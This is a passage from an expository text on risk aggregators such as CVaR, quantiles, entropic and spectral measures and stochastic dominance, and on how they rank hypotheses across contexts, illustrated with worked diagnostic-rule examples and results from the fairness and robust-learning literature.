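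If every failure is equally bad, CVaR cannot reverse the mean at any tail share. Let a hypothesis have risk s in a share p of the Q-weight and zero risk elsewhere. When p is no larger than α, the tail contains every failure and some contexts without one, so CVaR is sp/α. When p is larger, the tail contains nothing but failures, and CVaR is s. In both cases

CVaR_α = s × min(1, p/α).

CVaR never falls as p rises, so the hypothesis that fails in fewer contexts never has the higher CVaR. But the two can tie. At α = 0.05, a hypothesis that fails in 6% of contexts and one that fails in 30% both have a CVaR of s, although the second has five times the mean risk.

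Machine-learning researchers know this result from classification, where the usual test is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied a related method in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* An adversary reweights individual examples to maximize the loss, within a limit on how far the distribution can shift, and the learner picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. The paper proves that this worst-case loss, when below 1, ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. All errors have the same size, so the adversary can raise the loss only by moving weight from correct answers to wrong ones, and the worst-case loss depends only on the original error rate.

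The limits that Hu and colleagues considered do not directly include CVaR's cap. However, Zhai and colleagues used the formula above with s = 1 to give a short proof that any deterministic classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. If that error rate is below α, only classifiers with the same error rate can match its CVaR.

Holland (2024) generalised both results in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, showing that many other tail-sensitive criteria also select a classifier with the lowest error rate under zero-one loss. The paper also shows that if every available classifier has an error rate above α, they all tie with a CVaR of 1. If none does, the classifiers with the lowest CVaR are exactly those with the lowest error rate.

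Engineers usually train with a smoother loss that also depends on the model's confidence, so a tail measure can change what the model learns, but it may not change the test results. Hu and colleagues prove that, for common training losses and an unrestricted choice of models, the adversarial method has a solution that makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest ordinary error. They attribute this partly to the adversary having too much freedom, and propose limiting the adversary with assumptions about how the distribution can shift.

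Grouping cases into contexts is one way to limit the adversary, which can then change the weight of a whole hospital but cannot pick out the misdiagnosed patients within it. Context risks are error rates, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so reversals become possible again. One example is the pair of classifiers that Słowik and Bottou compared, which were wrong for 42% and 18% of the minority. The table compares CVaR at α = 0.1 over individual errors with CVaR over the two groups when the minority is a tenth of the population.

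| Classifier | Mean error | CVaR over individuals | CVaR over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.069 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Best for the worse-off group | 0.171 | 1 | 0.18 |

CVaR over individuals necessarily gives the same ordering as the mean, while CVaR over groups reverses it. An evaluator who reports a CVaR for a classifier should therefore state what it averages over.

Zhai and colleagues obtained graded losses without using groups, by having the classifier pick one of several models at random for each prediction. In their example, five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of the five are right on every case. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. The random choice among them also has 90% accuracy, but its CVaR is 0.2, because no case has more than a one-in-five chance of an error. They prove that a randomised model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic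 one with the same error rate. Each patient still receives either a right or a wrong diagnosis, though, and the expected number of errors is the same. Randomising helps by spreading the chance of error more evenly before the draw, which some evaluators will value more than others.

### A bound for small sets of contexts

A low CVaR limits the harm in any small set of contexts more tightly than a low mean does. Take a set with weight q no greater than α, and suppose that no risk is negative. Its total risk is q times its mean risk. This cannot exceed the total risk in the worst α of the weight, which is α × CVaR. Hence

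mean risk in the set ≤ (α/q) × CVaR_α.

At α = 0.05, the bound on the clinic's risk is 2.5 × 16.6 = 41.5 for h1 and 2.5 × 3.2 = 8 for h2. The actual risks are 40 and 5. The bounds from the ordinary means were 89 for h1 and 103 for h2, which put the rules in the wrong order. For any set of contexts with weight α or more, the mean risk is at most the CVaR, even if some risks are negative.

This guarantee is why CVaR is used when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) note that the mean loss of the worst fraction α of training examples bounds the loss of the worst group when α is close to the smallest group's share of the data. Strictly, α must be no larger than that share. If the group is 4% of the data and α is 5%, the group's loss could be up to 1.25 times the CVaR.

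Without group labels the bound can be very loose, because the worst individual cases may come from many groups. In the two-classifier example, the bounds on the minority's error rate are 0.69 and 1, while the actual rates are 0.42 and 0.18. Both bounds are correct, but an evaluator who chose the classifier with the lower bound would choose the one that is worse for the minority.

### The coherence axioms

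In finance, a risk measure is *coherent* if it satisfies four axioms that Philippe Artzner and colleagues set out in 1999. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR, with the split at the cut-off, satisfies all of them. Applied to contexts, they mean the following:

- Monotonicity: a hypothesis with no higher risk in any context has no higher CVaR.
- Translation: adding the same amount of risk in every context adds that amount to CVaR.
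- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every context risk by the same positive number multiplies CVaR by it, so a change in the unit of harm leaves the order alone.
- Subadditivity: if a hypothesis causes two kinds of harm, the CVaR of the total is no higher than the sum of the two separate CVaRs.

Because CVaR is monotonic, it never ranks a dominated hypothesis above one that dominates it, although it can tie them, as it does h2 and h3 at α = 0.02. The unsplit averages can violate monotonicity. Suppose a rule has risk 1 in contexts with 96% of the weight and 40 in the remaining 4%. At α = 0.05, the average over contexts at or above the cut-off is 2.56. If an engineer halves the risk in contexts with 94% of the weight, the cut-off stays at 1, but those contexts now fall below it and the average rises to 27. The score is about ten times as high, even though risk has not increased in any context.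 CVaR is 32.2 before and after the change.

The translation axiom applies only when the added risk is the same in every context. Suppose that city patients face an extra 50 units of risk that no diagnostic rule can prevent. The profiles become (51, 40) for h1 and (52, 5) for h2. The mean is still lower for h1, by 0.28, and CVaR at α = 0.05 is now lower for h1 too, at 51 against 52, because the worst 5% of the weight lies entirely in the city. The 35 units that h2 would save each clinic patient no longer affect CVaR. Unlike the ranking by mean, the ranking by CVaR can depend on harms that the choice of hypothesis does not affect, so an evaluator has to decide whether context risk should include them.

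CVaR is subadditive and positively homogeneous, so a mixture of hypotheses never has a CVaR above the average of their separate CVaRs. Suppose there are two contexts of equal weight, and hospitals randomly assign half of their patients to a rule with risks (0, 10) and half to one with risks (10, 0). At α = 0.5, each rule alone has a CVaR of 10, while the mixture has a risk of 5 in both contexts and a CVaR of 5. When both rules do worst in the same context, as h1 and h2 do at the clinic, the mixture's CVaR equals the average of their CVaRs.

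Subadditivity has a clear purpose in finance, where combining two portfolios should not create risk that neither had, but it is more debatable for contexts. If one clinic suffers both misdiagnoses and delays, then under the axiom the combined score cannot exceed the sum of the separate scores, even if patients who suffer both are worse off than that sum suggests. An evaluator can account for this by recording the interaction as an extra loss at that clinic before calculating CVaR.

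## Other risk functionals and the comparisons on which they agree

CVaR is one of several aggregators that give bad contexts extra influence. In their survey, Holland and Tanabe treat the mean as only one property of a loss distribution and argue that engineers should deliberately choose which property to minimise. The ranking of h1 and h2 depends on that choice. For some other pairs of hypotheses, a large family of aggregators gives the same ranking, and these pairs can be identified with a test called second-order stochastic dominance.

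In the definitions below, R is a hypothesis's risk in a context drawn at random with probabilities Q.

- Quantile at level p: the smallest number t such that contexts with risk at most t hold at least p of the weight. A higher p moves it towards the worst contexts.
- Entropic risk: (1/γ) log E[exp(γR)], with γ above 0. It is close to the mean when γ is small and approaches the worst case as γ grows.
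- Spectral measure: a weighted average of CVaRs at several tail shares. More weight on small tail shares makes it more sensitive to the worst contexts.
- Mean plus upper semideviation: E[R] + κ E[(R − E[R])₊], with κ between 0 and 1. The added term counts only risk above the mean.
- Mean plus variance: E[R] + λ Var(R), with λ above 0. The added term counts deviations on both sides of the mean.

| Aggregator | Setting | h1 | h2 | Lower value |
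|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 1.78 | 2.06 | h1 |
| Quantile | p = 0.95 | 1 | 2 | h1 |
| Quantile | p = 0.99 | 40 | 5 | h2 |
| Worst case | none | 40 | 5 | h2 |
| Entropic | γ = 0.01 | 1.95 | 2.06 | h1 |
| Entropic | γ = 0.02 | 2.17 | 2.06 | h2 |
| Spectral | half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.05 | 9.19 | 2.63 | h2 |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | κ = 0.25 | 1.97 | 2.07 | h1 |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | κ = 1 | 2.54 | 2.12 | h2 |
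| Mean plus variance | λ = 0.005 | 1.93 | 2.06 | h1 |
| Mean plus variance | λ = 0.02 | 2.38 | 2.06 | h2 |

Every aggregator here that has a parameter can rank either rule first, depending on the parameter's value, so naming the aggregator without that value does not determine the ranking.

### Quantiles and the harm beyond them

The contexts where h1 has a risk of 1 hold 98% of the weight, so h1's quantile is 1 at every level up to 0.98 and 40 at every level above that. If h1's risk at the clinic rose from 40 to 4,000, its 95% quantile would still be 1, but its mean would rise above h2's. A 95% quantile can therefore hide a harm that the mean would reveal.

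*On partial stochastic comparisons based on tail values at risk* (2024) lists this as one of two major drawbacks of the quantile, which finance calls value-at-risk. The other is that quantiles are not subadditive in general. Suppose that misdiagnoses cause a harm of 10 in 3% of contexts and delays cause a harm of 10 in a different 3%. Each kind of harm has a 95% quantile of 0, but their total has a 95% quantile of 10, because 6% of contexts have one or the other.

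The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its measure of market risk partly for the first of these reasons. Its January 2016 standards replaced the 99% quantile of trading losses with expected shortfall at 97.5%, which is CVaR at α = 0.025. For normally distributed losses the two measures are almost equal, at about 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. But a position that loses 1,000 in 0.9% of scenarios and nothing in the rest has a 99% quantile of 0 and an expected shortfall of 360. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) describes expected shortfall as popular in banking and insurance regulation.

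### Quantile Risk Minimization

The quantile does have a simple interpretation. If an engineer draws a new hospital from Q, the model's risk there is at most its 95% quantile with probability at least 0.95. Eastwood and colleagues used this interpretation in 2022 to propose Quantile Risk Minimization, a training method intended to be more robust than minimising the average and less cautious than minimising the worst case. The method minimises the p-quantile of risk. At p = 1 this is the worst-case problem. At p = 0.5 it minimises the median, which gives the average-case problem if the mean and median coincide for every available model.

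The quantile is less cautious than the worst case, but it is not always more robust than the average. The guarantee for h1 is true because a randomly drawn patient's context has a risk of 1 with probability 0.98, but it does not limit the harm in the remaining 2%. The quantile reflects a context of weight q only if its level is above 1 − q.

Eastwood and colleagues' algorithm computes the model's average loss on each training domain and estimates the distribution of those losses. It replaces each observed loss with a bell curve, so the estimated distribution extends beyond the worst loss in training. It then adjusts the model to lower the chosen quantile of that distribution. With ten training hospitals, a 99% quantile is an extrapolation that depends on how wide the engineer makes the bell curves. Eastwood and colleagues proved that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers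 of domains and of cases in each domain grow. They also proved that as the quantile level p approaches 1, the method favours models whose risk is the same in every domain, and that in certain linear settings such a model relies only on the causes of the outcome.

In an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, colour predicted the correct label well in training but was misleading in the test. A model given ordinary training classified 27.9% of test images correctly. The quantile method classified 71.4% correctly, close to the 72.1% for a model trained on grey images. Without an initial period of ordinary training, the quantile method's accuracy was only 53.4%. The researchers chose the settings for all the methods using performance on the test domain.

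Two larger datasets had enough domains to compare whole distributions of risk. One contains wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras, and the other contains molecules from more than 40,000 structural families.

| Test domains | Training method | Mean risk | 90% quantile | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Ordinary | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Cameras | Quantile, p = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |
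| Molecules | Ordinary | 0.051 | 0.13 | 16.04 |
| Molecules | Quantile, p = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 7.16 |

On the cameras, the quantile method lowered both the mean and the tail, so the two criteria did not conflict. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 test cameras may be too few, or too unlike the training cameras, to show the usual trade-off. On the molecules, ordinary training had a slightly lower mean but more than twice the highest risk, which resembles the choice between h1 and h2. But the families averaged only 3.6 molecules each, so a few badly predicted molecules could determine the highest risk.

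The probability in the guarantee also holds only if training and test domains are independent draws from the same Q. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They suggest collecting data from 100 randomly selected US hospitals before deploying a model nationwide. In an appendix they describe a variant that minimises CVaR across domains instead of the quantile, which would account for how high the risk is in the worst domains.

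### Exponential and spectral weights

Entropic risk depends on every context with positive weight. It averages exp(γR), which grows faster than R, so severe harms count for more than in the mean. The entropic risk of h1 is lower than that of h2 until γ reaches about 0.0154, where the order reverses. At γ = 0.1, the clinic contributes half of the average of exp(γR) for h1, and the entropic risks are 7.77 for h1 and 2.07 for h2.

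Because of this emphasis on severity, entropic risk distinguishes between two rules that have the same mean and the same CVaR at α = 0.05. One rule causes a harm of 1,000 in 0.1% of contexts, and the other causes a harm of 20 in 5% of them. At γ = 0.01, their entropic risks are about 314 and 1.1. But entropic risk is very sensitive to the estimate of the largest harm. Raising that estimate from 1,000 to 1,200 increases the mean from 1 to 1.2 and the entropic risk from about 314 to 510.

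The setting of γ also depends on the unit of harm. If an evaluator recorded harm in tenths of the present unit, every number would be ten times as large, and h1 and h2 would switch order at γ ≈ 0.00154. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because its tail share is a fraction of the weight and has no unit.

Spectral measures, which are mixtures of CVaRs, keep that advantage. *Random Variables, Monotone Relations and Convex Analysis* discusses risk measures that use quantiles and CVaRs, singly or in mixtures. A spectral measure sorts the contexts by risk and gives a unit of Q-weight at least as much influence in a worse context as in a better one. Even a small share of the plain mean in the mixture makes the best contexts count, which CVaR alone leaves out. When the mean is mixed with CVaR at α = 0.05, h2 has the lower value once CVaR makes up just over 2% of the total.

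Another spectral measure, which can be defined without a tail share, is the expected value of the higher risk when two contexts are drawn independently from Q. The chance that at least one draw is the clinic is 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, so h1 scores 1 + 39 × 0.0396 = 2.54 and h2 scores 2.12. With ten draws, the scores are 8.13 and 2.55.

### Penalties for spread

The two-draw scores equal those for mean plus upper semideviation at κ = 1 only because there are two contexts, which makes both added terms equal to q(1 − q) times the gap in risk. With q = 0.02, the added term for h1 is 0.0196 × 39 = 0.76.

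Adding the semideviation has the same effect as raising the clinic's weight from q to q + κq(1 − q). This less than doubles the weight even at κ = 1, whereas CVaR at α = 0.05 can multiply a weight by twenty. Since h2 has the lower mean when the clinic's weight is above 1/36, κ has to exceed about 0.40 to reverse the order. If the clinic started with a weight of 1%, no permitted κ would be enough. A variant that squares the excess over the mean, averages the squares and takes the square root is more sensitive to large gaps, and reverses the order at κ ≈ 0.06.

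Variance has a more basic flaw, because it also penalises unusually good contexts. A hypothesis with a risk of 1 in 98% of contexts and 0 in the rest dominates one with a risk of 1 everywhere, since it is better in 2% of contexts and worse in none. Its mean risk is 0.98 and its variance is 0.0196, so its score is 0.98 + 0.0196λ, while the other hypothesis scores 1. Once λ exceeds about 1.02, the dominated hypothesis has the lower, and therefore better, score.

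The same thing happens with h2 and h3. Their means are 2.06 and 3.04, and their variances are 0.176 and 0.078, because h3's higher risk in the common context is closer to the clinic's. For any λ above 10, an evaluator who minimised the mean plus λ times the variance would choose h3, which harms the city patients more and helps nobody. No value of λ is safe on every scale. Multiplying all risks by ten multiplies variances by a hundred, so the threshold of 1.02 in the first comparison would fall to 0.102. Using the standard deviation instead would remove the dependence on scale, but the dominated hypothesis in the first comparison would still be chosen for any multiplier above 1/7.

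This defect has attracted much attention because Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory made variance the most familiar measure of financial risk. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, proved that a penalty on the upper semideviation avoids the defect if κ is at most 1. (They worked with gains, where the penalty falls on outcomes below the mean.) The limit is needed because a larger κ can give good contexts a negative weight. In the comparison above, the good 2% of contexts have an effective weight of 0.02 − 0.0196κ, so if κ exceeded 1.02, lowering the risk there would raise the score.

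### A coherent measure at each level

Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, studied using separate risk measures within and across the semi-independent units of a system, such as regions that share disaster-relief supplies. They proved that the combined measure has the main coherence properties, including monotonicity, if the measures at both levels have them. A hospital could be one of the units without disclosing patient records, since it would only need to report a number.

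Dentcheva and Tian applied this structure to classification in August 2026, with a coherent measure at each level. The measure across groups can be the mean plus upper semideviation or a mixture of the mean and CVaR. The version they tested had a third level. It measured the errors of each group within each true class, combined the groups in that class, and then combined the classes. All three levels used the mean plus upper semideviation, with κ set to 0.1, 1 and 0.5, in that order.

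They compared it with a plain linear classifier and with methods that impose fairness constraints. They used two datasets. In one, Adult, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the other, the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance, and they trained on data from California and tested on eight states. Their main fairness measure was the lowest true positive rate of any group divided by the highest. A group's true positive rate is the share of its positive cases that the classifier identifies. The table gives averages over 100 runs. F1 is a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms.

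| Data and groups | Fairness ratio, plain | Fairness ratio, multi-level | F1, plain | F1, multi-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 3 racial groups | 0.743 | 0.876 | 0.781 | 0.789 |
| Insurance, 5 racial groups | 0.747 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.669 |
| Insurance, 10 groups by sex and race | 0.565 | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.669 |

When Dentcheva and Tian deliberately mislabelled the race of 20% of the training cases in Adult, the ratio fell only from 0.876 to 0.874. With sex as the attribute, their method did no better than the strongest competing method, one that limits the correlation between a person's group and the classifier's score. The average F1 for the insurance data also hides a difference between contexts. The multi-level method was more accurate than the plain classifier in five states but less accurate in Florida, Georgia and Texas. In the test with racial groups, its F1 in Texas was 0.639,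 compared with 0.675 for the plain classifier.

In further runs on the Adult data, increasing κ across groups from 0 to 1 raised the fairness ratio for race from 0.764 to 0.839. In the insurance data, the same change had almost no effect, and the gains came mainly from the level that combined the classes. The experiments therefore support the multi-level design as a whole more than a tail-sensitive measure across groups. A higher fairness ratio also doesn't prove that the worst-off group gained, because the ratio rises if the best-off group's rate falls.

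### First- and second-order dominance

Two kinds of stochastic dominance allow us to compare hypotheses without choosing a parameter. For losses, one hypothesis has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if, for every threshold t, the weight of contexts with risk above t is no greater. Equivalently, none of its quantiles is higher. *Second-order stochastic dominance* requires that the expected excess E[(R − t)₊] is no greater for any t. It allows a higher risk in some part of the distribution if a larger reduction further up the tail offsets it.

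Pareto dominance implies first-order dominance, which implies second-order dominance. The converses fail, partly because stochastic dominance ignores which context has which risk. With two equally weighted contexts, the risk profile (0, 10) first-order dominates (10, 1), even though switching to it from (10, 1) raises the risk for people in the second context from 1 to 10. An evaluator who uses stochastic dominance therefore has to accept that harms in equally weighted contexts are interchangeable.

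Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean–Risk Models*, proved the result that connects second-order dominance to CVaR. In terms of losses, one hypothesis has second-order dominance over another exactly when its CVaR is no higher at every tail share. The proof uses two formulas:

α CVaR_α = min over t of { αt + E[(R − t)₊] }

E[(R − t)₊] = max over α of { α (CVaR_α − t) }, with α from 0 to 1.

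The first is the minimisation formula for CVaR with both sides multiplied by α. If one hypothesis has no greater expected excess than another at any threshold, each expression inside the minimum is no greater for it, so its CVaR is no higher at any tail share. The second holds because the total excess over t is largest when α covers every context with risk above t and none with risk below it. It implies that, conversely, if one hypothesis has no higher CVaR than another at any tail share, its expected excess is no greater at any threshold.

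A fourth rule, h4, shows how second-order dominance differs from first-order dominance. Its risk is 1.9 in the common context and 12 at the clinic. Compared with h2, h4 is slightly better for city patients and worse for clinic patients, so neither rule Pareto-dominates the other. The 95% quantile is also lower for h4. For tail shares α of at least 0.02, the CVaR is 2 + 0.06/α for h2 and 1.9 + 0.202/α for h4. The CVaR of h4 is higher even at α = 1 (2.10 versus 2.06), and the gap widens as α falls to 0.02. For smaller tail shares, the CVaR stays at 5 for h2 and 12 for h4. So h2 has second-order dominance over h4.

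Guan and colleagues give another way to recognise such pairs. In terms of losses, adding a harm whose average is positive in adverse scenarios makes a position worse for anyone averse to risk. Replacing h2 with h4 adds 7 units at the clinic and removes 0.1 in the city. The average change is +7 over h2's worst 2% of contexts and +0.042 over all contexts, so the replacement is harmful however far the evaluator extends the tail. Replacing h2 with h1 adds 35 units at the clinic and removes 1 in the city, which raises average harm by 35 over the worst 2% but lowers it by 0.28 over all contexts.

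### Which comparisons depend on the choice

An aggregator is consistent with second-order dominance if its value is never higher for the dominating hypothesis than for the one it dominates. CVaR at any tail share is consistent, and so are the mean, the worst case and every spectral measure, because they are averages or limits of CVaRs. Entropic risk is consistent because exp(γR) rises at an increasing rate, and the expectation of any such function can be written as a combination of expected excesses over different thresholds.

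The semideviation needs slightly more work. With t equal to the mean μ, the second formula gives

μ + κ E[(R − μ)₊] = max over α of { (1 − κα) μ + κα CVaR_α }.

When κ is at most 1, neither coefficient is negative, so lower CVaRs cannot raise the result. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses dominance to rank language models, and lists the semideviation and CVaR as consistent and the standard deviation as inconsistent. The quantile respects first-order dominance but not second-order dominance, as h2 and h4 show.

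All the consistent aggregators therefore agree that h2 is at least as good as h3 and h4, although some settings produce ties. The result for h3 holds whatever the weights, because h2 Pareto-dominates h3. The dominance over h4 would disappear if the clinic's weight fell below about 1.4%, because h4 would then have the lower mean.

No such agreement exists for h1 and h2, because h1 has the lower mean and h2 has the lower worst-case risk. Whenever the mean and the worst case disagree in this way, neither hypothesis can have second-order dominance. If there are only two contexts and both hypotheses have their highest risk in the rare one, comparing the means and the worst cases is enough to determine dominance. The hypothesis with the lower risk in the rare context dominates exactly when its mean is also no higher, which is when the masking condition fails. With a clinic weight of 5% instead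 of 2%, h2 would also have the lower mean, and every consistent aggregator would rank it first.

With three or more contexts, agreement between the mean and the worst case is necessary but not sufficient for CVaR to rank two rules the same way at every tail share. In the earlier example, rule B had the lower mean and worst-case risk, but rule A had the lower CVaR at intermediate tail shares. If neither of two rules second-order dominates the other, CVaR ranks them in opposite orders at some pair of tail shares, so the ranking depends on the choice of tail share, which the risk profiles and Q do not determine.

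That choice need not be exact. *On partial stochastic comparisons based on tail values at risk* studies orders that require only some of these measures to agree. CVaR ranks h2 as better than h1 at every tail share below 72%, and so does any spectral measure that mixes only those CVaRs. An evaluator who cannot decide between a tail share of 1% and one of 50% can therefore still choose h2.

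## Which Pareto-optimal hypotheses each aggregator selects

Pareto dominance compares hypotheses context by context, so it doesn't depend on the aggregator. The *Pareto front* doesn't either, because it is the set of risk profiles of the hypotheses that no other hypothesis dominates. In the running example, the front consists of the profiles of h1 (1, 40), h4 (1.9, 12) and h2 (2, 5). It excludes h3 (3, 5), which h2 dominates. The aggregator only determines which of the three hypotheses the evaluator chooses. The mean selects h1, and CVaR at α = 0.05 selects h2. Neither selects h4 for any choice of weights or tail share.

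### Supported and unsupported points

Minimising an average with only positive weights always selects a point on the front, but some points on the front do not minimise the average for any set of weights. These points are called *unsupported*, and the rest are *supported*.

If the clinic has weight q, the mean risks are 1 + 39q for h1, 1.9 + 10.1q for h4 and 2 + 3q for h2. The lowest is h1's when q is below 1/36 and h2's when q is above it. Hypothesis h4 comes closest at q = 1/36, where its mean is 2.18 and h1 and h2 tie at 2.08, so h4 is unsupported because no weight gives it the lowest mean.

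A graph with the risk in one context on each axis shows why. Each hypothesis is a point, and points with the same average risk lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. As the line moves towards lower risk, the last point it touches is the hypothesis with the lowest average. An unsupported point lies in a dent in the front, so for any weights, a point on one side of the dent or the other has a lower average. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes the same limit for models trained on several tasks, where minimising a weighted sum of the losses finds only the convex part of the front.

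If some weights are zero, the chosen hypothesis may not be Pareto-optimal. Lee and colleagues note that it is then only guaranteed to be *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning no other hypothesis is strictly better in every context. For example, h3 ties with h2 when all the weight is on the clinic.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied when training runs into such dents. They used linear networks with several prediction tasks, which correspond to contexts here. A shared layer condenses each input into a few numbers, and each task has its own final layer that predicts from them. When there are fewer shared numbers than tasks, the tasks compete. For networks with a single shared number, Hu and colleagues proved, under some assumptions about the shape of the front, that weighted sums can reach the whole front only if no two tasks' best predictions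 are negatively correlated, possibly after reversing the signs of some of them. In a simple random model, the chance of this falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

They also trained 100,000 such models with random weights on three robot-arm tasks. The results clustered around solutions that favoured one or two of the tasks. Two algorithms designed for multiple objectives found more balanced solutions, which none of the weighted sums had reached. However, in earlier experiments on larger, non-linear networks, well-tuned weighted sums did as well as such algorithms. The theory covers only linear networks, so it doesn't show how common these dents are in practice.

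### An unsupported point that CVaR selects

Suppose that two contexts have equal weight and that three rules have risks *a* = (1, 10), *b* = (10, 1) and *c* = (6, 6) in them. None dominates another. Changing the weights so that the first context has weight w gives *a* and *b* mean risks of 10 − 9w and 1 + 9w. These add up to 11, so at least one is 5.5 or less. The mean risk of *c* is always 6, so *c* never has the lowest mean risk for any w.

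With the equal weights, *a* and *b* each have a CVaR of 10 for tail shares α up to 0.5 and 1 + 4.5/α for larger ones. This falls to 6 at α = 0.9, so CVaR selects *c* at every tail share below 0.9.

| Rule | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.9 | CVaR, α = 0.6 | CVaR, α ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | 5.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| *c* | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On the graph, the lines of equal CVaR have a corner where the two risks are equal, because the heavier weight moves from one context to the other at that point. The corner reaches into the dent where *c* lies, so CVaR can select *c*. But h1, h2 and h4 all have their highest risk at the clinic, so for those three rules CVaR is an average with a higher clinic weight. No such average selects h4, so CVaR can't select it either.

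An evaluator can make any point on the front selectable by subtracting a constant from each context's risk before taking the worst case. Słowik and Bottou call these calibration constants. If the constants are h4's own risks, 1.9 and 12, the largest excess of risk over the constants is 0 for h4, 0.1 for h2 and 28 for h1, so h4 wins. Using a hypothesis's own risks as the constants works for any point on the front, because a hypothesis with a largest excess below 0 would need a lower risk in every context. The choice of constants therefore decides the result and needs its own justification. Słowik and Bottou suggest using the lowest risk that the chosen type of model can achieve in each context separately. Here those risks are 1 and 5, and the largest excess is 35 for h1, 7 for h4 and 1 for h2, so h2 wins.

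### Tossing a coin between two rules

If the evaluator can randomise, *c* is no longer on the front. Suppose a fair coin decides for each patient whether *a* or *b* makes the diagnosis. The expected risk in each context is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, and the profile (5.5, 5.5) dominates *c*. Any probability of using *a* from 4/9 to 5/9 also gives a profile that dominates *c*. Similarly, using h1 for a tenth of patients and h2 for the rest gives (1.9, 8.5), which dominates h4.

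Randomising between two hypotheses can produce any risk profile on the straight line between theirs, so allowing it makes the Pareto front convex. Hu and colleagues propose randomisation as a remedy for multi-task networks, since every point on the new front minimises some weighted average of the risks.

Randomising is a reasonable alternative to *c* if each patient gets a separate toss and there are many patients, because the average harm in each context will then be close to 5.5. It is less reasonable if one toss decides the rule for the whole health service, because one context will then have a risk of 10. An evaluator who cares about that outcome could treat each combination of context and coin result as a separate case. Half of the weight would then fall on cases with a risk of 1 and half on cases with a risk of 10, as with *a* alone, and CVaR would again favour *c* at every tail share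 below 0.9.

Randomised decisions can also be hard to justify to the people they affect. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives healthcare as an example, where a randomised policy would leave part of the choice of treatment to a random number generator. A hospital might accept *c*'s extra half unit of risk to avoid randomising treatment.

### Convex sets and the weights behind a CVaR choice

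A set of attainable profiles is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members, as it does when randomising is allowed. If the set is convex, any hypothesis that minimises CVaR also minimises an ordinary average under some reweighted Q.

The reason is that CVaR is the highest average under any permitted reweighting. Minimising it can be treated as a game in which an evaluator picks a profile to make the average low and an opponent picks permitted weights to make it high. Both choose from convex sets, and the average is linear in each choice. If the set of profiles is also closed and bounded, the minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice. The evaluator's equilibrium profile minimises CVaR. It also minimises the average under the opponent's equilibrium weights, because otherwise the evaluator could gain by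 switching.

When mixtures of *a* and *b* are allowed and α = 0.5, the evaluator chooses the fair coin and the opponent gives each context a weight of one half. Under those weights, *a*, *b* and all their mixtures have the same average risk, 5.5, so the weights alone don't identify the fair coin as the best choice. An evaluator who knew only the weights might deploy *a* and leave the second context with a risk of 10.

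Most neural networks are not convex in this sense. Słowik and Bottou show that, for such networks, a solution to the worst-group problem can be a local maximum of the matching average. Common training algorithms for the worst-group problem repeatedly raise the weight of groups with high losses and retrain on the new average. These algorithms fail to find a solution when it is not a local minimum of the matching average. Słowik and Bottou think such cases are unlikely in very large networks, and conclude that using these algorithms is in practice much the same as minimising a well-chosen average.

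### Priors and the complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, a broader result that goes back to Wald's work in 1947, states that, under certain conditions, every undominated decision rule minimises the average risk under some prior. *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) gives a geometric proof in which the contexts are possible states of the world, the prior is a probability distribution over them, and the decision-maker may randomise.

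The profiles, attainable or not, that are at least as good as an undominated rule's in every state form a convex set. The attainable profiles also form a convex set, and the two sets meet only at the rule's own profile, so a flat surface through that point separates them. Its slope gives each state a nonnegative weight, and dividing these weights by their total gives a prior under which no attainable profile has a lower average than the rule's. The proof assumes that the states form a compact set, that risks vary continuously from state to state, and that the attainable set includes its own lower boundary.

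The prior is often not unique. Among the rules in the running example, h2 minimises the average for any clinic weight of at least 1/36 (about 2.8%). An evaluator who chooses h2 because of its CVaR thus makes the same choice as someone who averages with any such weight. But this doesn't show that the evaluator believes the clinic is that common, or thinks its patients should count for that much.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rule is undominated. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi give the example of estimating several unknown means from one noisy observation of each. With three or more means, the James–Stein estimator, which scales all the observations by a common factor, has lower expected squared error than the seemingly natural choice of using each observation as the estimate of its mean, so it dominates that choice. Other estimators dominate James–Stein.

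### Combining Pareto-optimal models

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi use the theorem to study how to combine several Pareto-optimal models into one. Mixing the models directly can produce a dominated result. Suppose we add a rule *d*, with a risk of 4 in both contexts, to *a* and *b* from before. All three are supported, but choosing between *a* and *b* with a fair coin gives a risk of 5.5 in both contexts, which *d* dominates.

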